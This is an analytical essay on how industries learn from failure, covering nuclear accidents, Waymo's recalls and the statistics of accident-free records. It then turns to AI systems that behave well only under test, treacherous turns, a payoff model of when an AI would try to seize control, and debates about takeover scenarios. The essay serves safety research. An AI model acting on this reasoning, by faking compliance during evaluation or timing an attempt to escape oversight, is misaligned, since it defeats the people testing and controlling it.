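Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organisations around the world that launch rockets into orbit learned more from their failures than from their successes. Failures in this industry are hard to conceal, as University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) notes, which makes it a useful one to study. Earlier research had found that organisations usually perform better as they gain experience, but it had not separated successes from failures. Madsen and Desai estimated how much each improved later performance and how quickly the benefit wore off. They found that organisations lost the knowledge gained from successes sooner.

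The study probably overrepresents organisations that recovered, because a programme that shuts down after a bad failure has no later launches to count. Still, the result fits what happened at NASA. In October 2002, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and struck a booster. The mission succeeded, so people at NASA took it as evidence that foam was tolerable, and the agency kept flying. Three months later, foam broke off again and damaged the wing of Columbia, which disintegrated on its way home with seven astronauts on board. NASA responded on the scale the problem required only after this disaster. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* describes a commission that went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews.

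In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send other plants clearer instructions. Those instructions had not reached Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania by March 1979, when a valve stuck open there. Operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

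American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations before the end of that year. It inspects and compares plants and circulates reports of minor faults, and its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. It did not cover Soviet plants. Designers there had learned from tests in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power of a certain type of reactor. They promised changes but had not made them by April 1986, when operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button on one of these reactors and it exploded. Three years later, plant operators from both sides of the Cold War set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators to exchange inspections and reports.

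By 2011 the nuclear industry had good ways to share lessons, but Fukushima showed that a company could learn of a danger and still fail to protect against it. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had calculated that a tsunami there might reach 15.7 metres. The plant was protected against only about 6 metres. TEPCO's managers asked for further study instead of building defences, and the regulator did not force them to build any. The tsunami of March 2011 flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, survived because its owner had built it on higher ground. Japan's parliamentary inquiry called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade".

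### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents will eventually happen, even under good management, in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means that the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, which means that one event follows another so quickly or rigidly that people have no time to step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. On the two MAX flights, for instance, one bad sensor produced false stall warnings and conflicting speed readings while MCAS was pushing the nose down.

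Perrow also thought that such systems need to be managed in two incompatible ways. Their complexity means that people on the spot must be free to improvise, but their tight coupling leaves no time for discussion and so requires strict central control. He advised abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, instead studied organisations that ought to have had many accidents but had few. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations. The group spent time on aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a short moving deck, often at night. The crews switch between the two styles of control that Perrow considered incompatible. In routine work they obey the hierarchy, but even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. They train constantly, several people check each important step, and officers praise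 people who report their own mistakes.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard test of Perrow's theory, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. Sagan found many more close calls in declassified records than the public had known about.

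Several nuclear close calls came from safety measures. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Pilots were already in their planes when an officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It was flying there to check that the radar had not come under attack. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with the bomber and the radar at once, as they expected to in a Soviet strike.

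Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. The military did sometimes learn, and it stopped routine flights with nuclear weapons after the Thule crash. But officers had reasons to play down mistakes that might end their careers, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking. La Porte objected, rightly it seems, that the Berkeley group had never promised perfect safety and that the two theories answer different questions. Eight decades without an accidental nuclear war fit the Berkeley group's view, but avoiding one occasionally depended on a single officer with a car, as Perrow's theory would suggest. The practical difference is in what an organisation does after a close call. An aircraft carrier's crew discusses it the same day, while much of what Sagan found had been in classified files for decades.

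### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest comparison with AI, because they rely heavily on machine learning and companies have introduced them in steps. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel. They had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of about 58).

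This is Waymo's own analysis, but other researchers can check much of it because it uses crash reports that federal law requires. It adjusts for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars keep to roads the company has mapped in advance. The number of crashes has risen as the fleet has grown. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that crashes tripled in Los Angeles while the rate per mile fell. A gap of 3 to 58 is too large for flaws in the comparison to explain, and it is some of the best evidence for the modest version of the claim.

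But the crash rate can't reveal every fault. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars would slow or stop for school buses with flashing red lights, then drive on while children might be crossing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists 12 citations and no collisions, so the fault would not have appeared in the injury figures. Waymo updated the software in every affected car by November 17 and believed that the cars now did better than human drivers. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, which had cameras on its buses, had counted five more incidents in November after the update. By January 23, 2026, when the NTSB began its own investigation, the district had documented 23 incidents in all, according to Education Week (2026).

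In November 2026 the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that most of the known violations had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citations since March, so the company may have learned the lesson four months later than it thought.

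Freeways have gone worse. Waymo had tested on them for years before it offered rides to the public there in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

- On April 11 and 19, 2026, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then made changes and lifted the restriction.
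- On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
- In June it recalled 3,871 cars and sent them new software that was better at recognising construction zones. Freeway driving resumed on June 25.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. Nobody was hurt. On November 11, California barred the company from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. It then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and the only remedy for the time being was to keep them off freeways. The human benchmark in Waymo's safety comparison excludes freeways, so the 95 percent figure doesn't measure safety on freeways, where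 these incidents happened.

Two features of this episode matter for AI in general. First, the cars fail together, because seven copies of one program can easily make the same odd mistake on the same day, which seven human drivers would rarely do. Second, each expansion brings situations that earlier driving didn't cover. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes this happening across 15 cities. In May, the company also had to recall cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

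Still, regulators could see the failures and restrict only the driving that was going wrong. When they can't, they may stop a company's driverless operation altogether, as happened to Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision and pulled the car over to the side of the road as a safety manoeuvre, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first accounts to officials left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, partly for misrepresenting the safety of its cars. A California State Assembly paper records that Cruise lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a driver. General Motors stopped funding its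 robotaxis in December 2024.

Engineers could repair the fault in Cruise's cars, and the company recalled 950 of them to do so, but it lost its permits largely because officials could no longer believe what it told them. The risk of losing permits this way gives companies a strong reason to be candid, provided that outsiders can find out when they aren't. California has since tightened its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the changes in April 2026, about seven months before the state restricted Waymo.

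### Which of these conditions hold for general-purpose AI?

The technologies that improved most had frequent failures that people could see and survive. Their designs changed slowly, and people who didn't work for the manufacturer investigated what went wrong.

General-purpose AI fails often. Chatbots and agents handle so many requests that developers can collect more faults in a week than an airline sees in years. Developers can also distribute fixes faster than companies in almost any other industry. Waymo updated its fleet in two weeks, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user at once. Models that anyone can download are an exception, because nobody can recall the copies.

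AI failures are less consistently visible. People may never notice bad advice or a subtle error in a thousand lines of code. Unlike a cracked engine mount, a model may also appear sound only during testing.

AI's failures have been survivable so far, largely because people have not given it much control over crucial resources. Whether they stay survivable depends partly on how tightly people couple AI to those resources. A grid company that makes its AI wait ten minutes for approval before switching a line has time to notice a mistake, as a stock exchange does when it halts trading. But the company loses some of the speed it bought the AI for.

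The comparison with aviation is weakest on stability, because AI changes much faster than aircraft do. Boeing had trouble after adding one unfamiliar system to a 50-year-old aircraft design. AI developers replace their main models several times a year, sometimes using new training methods, and the same model may write poems for one customer and run a warehouse for another. An airline pilot's experience stays useful for decades, but a safety team's knowledge of a model may be out of date before the team has finished investigating its faults.

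Outside investigation is the condition that governments could most easily provide. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which is a first step toward mandatory reporting. But AI still has no investigator with the authority of the NTSB, which can take the wreckage and flight recorder after a plane crash and publish its findings. When an AI model fails, the logs, the model and most of the people who understand it are inside the company that built it.

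## How much does a record without disasters prove?

Suppose that AI agents have worked on a country's power grids, banks and software for several years and nothing terrible has happened. People will rightly take this as evidence that the agents are safe. But for rare disasters the evidence is much weaker than most people expect, and fairly simple statistics show how much weaker.

### The rule of three

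Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of operations in which nobody died. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) recommended that they use a rule Hanley had published in 1983. If none of n patients had a complication, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is at most about 3/n.

To see why, let p be the chance of a failure in one trial. The chance of no failure is then 1 − p in one trial and (1 − p)^n in n independent trials. The higher p is, the luckier a clean record would be. The 95 percent bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

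(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in any of them had died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate of such harm could still have been 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

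By the rule of three, a million agent runs without a serious incident are still consistent with a rate of up to 3 incidents per million runs. At a billion runs a day, that would mean up to 3,000 serious incidents a day, though the true number may well be zero. To lower the upper bound to one incident a year, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion runs without a serious incident, which would take three years at that rate of use.

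The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a report of no harm. If a company's monitoring catches only one serious incident in ten, the ceiling is ten times higher, and a million runs with no known incident are consistent with up to 30,000 serious incidents a day.

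### How long will a good run last?

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has never failed is likely to keep working. They assumed that it fails at a constant but unknown rate, λ per hour, so its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). They represented an observer's initial ignorance of λ by treating every rate as equally plausible.

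After t hours without a failure, high rates look less plausible. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives each rate a weight of t × e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over all rates, using those weights:

∫ t e^(−λt) × e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s)

A system that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has about a 9 percent chance of running for another 10,000.

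The figure depends on how the observer expresses ignorance. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the standard ways of expressing it can conflict when nothing has gone wrong yet. One common alternative gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the even chance to 71 percent. Either way, a clean record is reassuring only about a future period of roughly the same length.

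A record without disasters is weaker evidence about the coming year when the use of AI is growing. With constant use, ten years without a disaster give a 91 percent chance that the eleventh will also pass without one. But if use doubles every year, the eleventh year will contain slightly more use than the first ten combined, so the chance is only about 50 percent. If use keeps doubling, the chance is still about 50 percent after twenty years without a disaster, so the record alone never gives more confidence about the year ahead.

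The obvious remedy is to control the growth. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes how to do this for driverless cars. The operator calculates how far the fleet can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. Each accident-free mile extends that distance, and the operator adds cars only as fast as the limit allows. This is a sound statistical case for gradual deployment, but it requires some initial confidence in the cars and an operator willing to wait.

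### Too reliable to test

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that they match it, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

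More common harms are easier to measure, and a few million miles would be enough for injuries. Strong evidence from other sources also reduces the number of miles needed. Bishop and colleagues note that 69 million miles would be enough for someone already 90 percent confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. Waymo's cars have now driven almost 275 million miles, but its engineers changed the software along the way.

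Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a program that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a program would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

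Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't make the test practical. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, removing six bugs cut one program's chance of failing on each input from 98 percent to below 0.1 percent. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, but the rest can stay hidden almost indefinitely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

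AI developers have one big advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run a huge number of copies of a model at once. A million copies would accumulate 10 billion hours in about 14 months. For faults that turn up in ordinary use, this could give the AI industry evidence that aviation could never get from testing. But the model would have to stay the same throughout, and the copies would have to meet the situations that matter.

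Software can be very reliable before anyone can demonstrate that it is. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in 1990. They advised against depending on software to be that reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and plants relied on separate safety mechanisms for the additional reliability they needed.

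### New models and wider permissions

These calculations assume that the system stays the same, that its working conditions stay the same, and that failures are independent. AI companies routinely break all three assumptions.

When a company replaces its model, the old model's record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two are alike. One way to use that record is to treat each release as a trial of the company's methods. Littlewood and Strigini show that after n successes in n trials, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next trial to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company's last five models were all safe, the probability that the next will be safe is 6/7, or about 86 percent, even if each of the five completed billions of runs. Littlewood and Strigini considered even this formula optimistic, because successive products are rarely as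 alike as it assumes.

In ordinary misbehaviour, AI models seem to resemble their predecessors a good deal. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with one OpenAI model and had its unreleased successor write the next reply. They used the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to predict the rates after release, and their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same was about as accurate overall, because many of them had barely changed.

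The worst prediction by Williams and colleagues was for calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high, apparently because the simulation did not reproduce real conditions closely enough. They set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 percent of traffic. With a billion conversations a day, a misbehaviour just below that threshold could still happen almost 30,000 times a day.

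Wider permissions change the conditions an AI works under, even when the model stays the same. A grid AI that has drafted a million switching orders for human approval has no record of working without that approval. The old record is still useful evidence, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much such evidence adds in an example about driverless cars. The car has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting that is easier than the old one, which gives 84.4 percent confidence that it meets its safety target there. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this to only about 89.9 percent, and further old evidence adds very little.

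Safety tests can provide much less assurance about an agent if a customer gives it somewhere to save its work, which the customer may think of as a convenience. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an agent that must complete four steps to do something dangerous, such as acquiring resources for itself. Testers let it try each step ten times, and it fails every time. They want to be 97.5 percent confident that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 percent. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results justify that confidence for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent can save its progress, they justify it for only 10.

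Copies of a model share its faults, so a million copies doing similar tasks provide fewer than a million independent trials, perhaps far fewer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) works out what a very cautious assessor should conclude when independence is in doubt. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because an extremely long run of passes can also be a sign that the tests keep repeating one another. Shared faults also make failures worse. A grid company might cope with 3,000 mistakes spread over a day but lose the whole grid if they all happened in the same minute.

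### A system that behaves well only under test

Unlike an engine, an AI system might behave differently when someone is watching. A misaligned system could behave well until it had enough power to do as it liked, which people call a treacherous turn. Recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

Suppose that you start with a 10 percent chance that a system is of this kind, and that a genuinely safe system always passes. The system then passes 100 tests. If a treacherous system never slips, both kinds would pass every time, so you have learned nothing and the chance is still 10 percent. If it slips in 1 percent of tests, it would pass all 100 with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.366. Bayes' theorem then gives

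(0.1 × 0.366) / (0.1 × 0.366 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.0366 / 0.9366 ≈ 3.9 percent.

The rate of slips matters more than the number of tests:

| A treacherous system slips in | Chance that it is treacherous after 100 clean tests | After 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 10% | 10% |
| 1 test in 1,000 | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 1 test in 100 | 3.9% | 0.0005% |
| 1 test in 10 | 0.0003% | Practically 0 |

Nobody knows which row applies. If you split the initial 10 percent evenly between systems that never slip and systems that slip in 1 percent of tests, 100 clean tests lower the total to 7.1 percent. No number of clean tests can lower it below 5.3 percent, because they can't rule out the systems that never slip.

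*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a more general version of this. If a system can detect signs that it is being tested and change its behaviour in response, then good behaviour in a finite set of tests can't distinguish an aligned system from one that merely complies during tests. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and it behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that such a model is possible and easy to make, but not that ordinary training produces one. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests remain useful for finding faults.

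Small slips are therefore some of the most valuable evidence developers can get. Suppose a safe system slips by accident in 1 test in 1,000, while a treacherous one slips in 1 in 100. A single slip in 100 tests would raise the chance of treachery from 10 percent to about 31 percent, which ought to be enough to start a serious investigation. A company that trains the model until the slip disappears may be throwing this evidence away. If the training removes the slip but leaves the underlying aim, the system has moved to the top row of the table, where further tests are useless.

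Developers can also learn from tests a model passes by measuring how close it came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each question would draw a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical, even when the model almost always refused. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of questions grows. With only 900 questions, they could forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. But the method works only if the test questions resemble those in real use, so it would miss a behaviour that appears only when a system has power.

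### What other evidence can add

Because good behaviour is ambiguous, Santos-Grueiro argues that verifying alignment requires information beyond a system's inputs and outputs. The most direct source is the model's internal workings. Suppose a detector reads a model's internal activity and raises an alarm for 80 percent of treacherous systems and 10 percent of safe ones. If it raises no alarm, the chance of treachery falls from 10 percent to 2.4 percent. That one reading is stronger evidence of safety than 100 clean tests would be if a treacherous system misbehaved in 1 percent of tests, and it still works on a system that never misbehaves in tests. The 80 percent figure is the weak point. Researchers can measure a detector's accuracy on models they have deliberately trained to deceive, but a model that came to deceive in some other way might look quite different inside. A second reading of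 the same model with the same detector would add little, because it would probably repeat any mistake in the first.

Formal proof can cover every possible input, including those that no tester would think of. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that no useful program was simple enough for a proof to give practically complete assurance. Engineers have since proved important properties of real compilers and operating systems. But Littlewood and Strigini's more basic objection, that a proof is about a formal description that may not match the world, still holds. Nobody has a formal description of "does not want power" to use in a proof. Proof is more promising for the ordinary software around an AI system. For example, engineers might prove that a grid controller cannot alter the meter readings that trigger the handback to the old software.

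Stress tests are meant to make slips more likely. Civil engineers load a bridge with more weight than it will carry in use, and if it holds, they can trust it with normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that this reasoning works poorly for software, which usually fails on an odd combination of inputs rather than under excessive load. For a treacherous system, though, temptation might work like the extra weight. If testers leave a password lying around or pretend that the monitoring is off, the rate of slips might rise from 1 percent to 10 percent. In that case, 100 clean tests would reduce a 10 percent chance that the system is treacherous to 0.0003 percent, instead of 3.9 percent. The temptation has to be convincing, however, because a system that recognises the trap has no reason to slip.

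## Do lessons from weaker AI carry over to stronger AI?

People can have years of good data about AI and still draw the wrong conclusion about the next system. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how this might happen. AI systems take over driving trains, cars and military vehicles. There are occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic or a drone firing at civilians. Investigators blame bad judgment by the software, so engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

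In Bostrom's original version of the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates only while it is weak. He imagines researchers who are close to a general AI that can improve itself. By then, anyone who still worries looks foolish because alarmists have been wrong for years, and large industries and scientific careers depend on the next step. The researchers carefully test the AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, where it behaves well, and behaves better as they make it more intelligent. Then they let it out, and disaster follows.

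### Why the inference fails

Weak AI does harm mostly through incompetence, so making it more intelligent makes it safer, whatever its aims. Even a system with bad aims does best by cooperating while it can't overpower anyone, since its owners would otherwise switch it off, and a smarter system is better at working this out. The safety record therefore improves as weak systems get smarter, which can mislead people into expecting the same of strong ones. More data from weak systems wouldn't correct this mistake, as it would if people had merely been unlucky, but would make them more confident in a pattern that is about to end.

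Suppose that an AI has an aim its developers did not intend. If it cooperates, it gets 20 units of whatever it wants. If it seizes control it gets 100, but if it tries and fails it gets nothing, because people shut it down. Let p be its chance of success. Seizing control is the better choice only when

p × 100 > 20, so p > 20 percent.

The AI cooperates at 5 percent and still cooperates at 19 percent, when it is also better at its job and has fewer accidents. At 21 percent it tries to seize control. So even when an AI's abilities grow smoothly, its behaviour can change abruptly.

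There might still be a warning. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month might get only 2 units by cooperating, so it would do better to try as soon as its chance of success exceeded 2 percent. Most attempts at such odds would fail, and people would learn from them. If AI systems differ enough in what they want and how long they expect to last, some will probably try early and reveal the problem before more patient ones can win. But if nearly all of them are copies of one model with similar prospects, there may be no early attempts to learn from.

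Bostrom's treacherous turn doesn't require an AI that schemes from the start. Suppose an AI aims to make its project's sponsor happy. For years it can do this only by giving useful answers, being charming and earning money, and it gets better at all three. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Even a perfect lie detector would have found no deception before then. In another variant, the AI doesn't mind being shut down because it expects its developers to give its successor a similar aim. It deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure trust their next design too much.

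### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a dangerously intelligent AI with the wrong aims would kill everyone and nobody could try again. He accepts that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, and he thinks that with unlimited retries they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* identifies the need to succeed on the first critical try as one of the two biggest dangers on Yudkowsky's long list. The other is that developers train an AI to be safe in safe conditions, but the training has to work in dangerous ones.

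Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, developed the argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their colleague Bensinger (2025), in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends it with the example of a ruler who feels safe from a coup because the general receives only one new soldier a day. The general will eventually have enough soldiers to win, and tests done before then don't reliably show what he will do. If the ruler could read the general's mind and found him wondering whether a coup would succeed yet, the ruler might train him to stop wondering, but the training would still have to hold once a coup would succeed.

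So gradual progress alone doesn't remove the critical try, but it gives the ruler time to do other things, such as appointing a second general.

The phrase "first critical try" can also make failure sound likely when it need not be. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that taking a sip from a bottle of water is a critical try on whether the water contains a deadly poison. You couldn't learn from that mistake, but you drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. A critical try is worth fearing only if there is some reason to think failure is fairly likely, and with AI it might not be. Perhaps ordinary training doesn't produce systems that fake good behaviour to get power later. In that case the first critical try would go well even if nobody had worked out how to prevent such faking, although it would still be reckless to take the risk without knowing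 whether training produces such systems.

People sometimes get hard things right the first time, and Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing. Engineers managed it by working in safer settings that were similar enough to the real one. NASA sent two crews around the Moon and back before it tried to land one. On this analysis, the central worry about AI is that no safe setting is similar enough. A misaligned AI might behave differently precisely because it had a real opportunity to take over, whereas lunar gravity is the same whether or not a crew means to land.

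Rehearsals can mislead engineers even when nothing is trying to fool them. Adler observes in a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until a spacecraft enters the Martian atmosphere. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999, probably because its software mistook the jolt of the legs unfolding for touchdown and cut the engines too soon.

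In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, accuses Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Christiano accepts that people get a single critical try at alignment, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can produce alignment failures in small models and try to fix them. They can also set standards for understanding a model's inner workings and see that their understanding still falls short. But nothing forces a company to solve these problems before it builds something dangerous, and it has no way to know which small model resembles the real danger. Christiano therefore thinks that having one critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists.

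Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems provide information, so the dispute is over how useful it is. Bensinger argues that work on current AI is relevant but insufficient. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had reviewed the book critically, asked how anyone could be so confident of that, especially if AI helps with the research and people find ways to gain more time. The question is fair, given the certainty expressed in the book's title. But it gives less support to the strong version of the claim, which requires the work to be sufficient, and MacAskill doesn't say that it will be. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1 to 10 percent and favours trying nearly everything that might reduce it.

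MacAskill also suggested that a misaligned AI could be safe to live with if it disliked risk. In the example above, suppose the AI values each outcome at the square root of its units, so that a guaranteed 20 units is worth about 4.5 and a successful takeover is worth 10. It would then hold back until its chance of success was about 45 percent instead of 20 percent, which would give people considerably longer to notice and correct its aims. Bensinger replied that cooperating can be risky too, since people might build a new AI that threatens the old one. A dislike of risk, however strong, also won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to win.

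### Who could take over?

Clara Collier, editor of the magazine Asterisk, thought the book had neglected the basic question of whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance. Harms (2025) answered for MIRI's side in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that a weak AI that tried to take over and failed might teach people something, but wouldn't give them experience with AI strong enough to succeed. Collier replied that this argument relied on a lot of unstated assumptions.

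One such assumption is that a single system will at some point be able to defeat everyone else. Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AI could disempower humanity:

- one AI could do it alone;
- several AIs could do it if they coordinated;
- many AIs would do it if they all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating;
- many AIs would do it if they all sought power over a long period, again without coordinating.

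Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly avoid ever being at the mercy of one AI, and should try to, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Then a treacherous AI would lose, and people would learn from its attempt. But they might need other AIs to resist it, such as an AI that defends computers against an AI hacker, and those AIs might be able to take over together. People could try to stop them from communicating secretly, but that would not help if a war or a natural disaster gave many of them the same opportunity at about the same time.

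Experience helps most when failures are far apart. If one AI escapes from its developer in January and another in July, people may have contained the first and repaired the weakness it used before the second gets out. If the escapes are three days apart, people probably won't have done both in time.

Copies of a model that share the same goals count as one AI in this analysis. A country that ran its power grid, banks and army on a single model would therefore have much less protection than one would expect from the number of copies. Carlsmith also notes that AI may become able to take over gradually, through a series of systems that each have better odds than the last. That makes failed attempts more likely, which favours the claim, but it also means that the critical attempt may happen without anyone recognising it.

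### How trial and error breaks down

Long before any AI could take over, people can fail to learn from mistakes because they don't see them. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) starts from how engineers normally work, which is to try a design, see what goes wrong and repeat until it works. Wentworth thinks that humanity probably survives if alignment can be handled that way, and that safety researchers should therefore concentrate on the cases where it can't. This is a sensible way to choose research topics, but it is not evidence about how likely those cases are.

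Two of these failures are familiar ones. AI capabilities might jump so suddenly that the first system after the jump has to be right already, or a system might deceive its testers. Wentworth thinks other failures would happen more reliably, and the first is that problems get hidden. Suppose a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They will fix some errors, but they will also write software that fails silently. Customers are no better off, and the executive has lost the information needed to help them. Wentworth argues that training AI on human feedback hides problems in the same way, because it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. The AI doesn't have to be cunning for this to happen, because even in weak models, training favours behaviour that exploits mistakes people regularly make.

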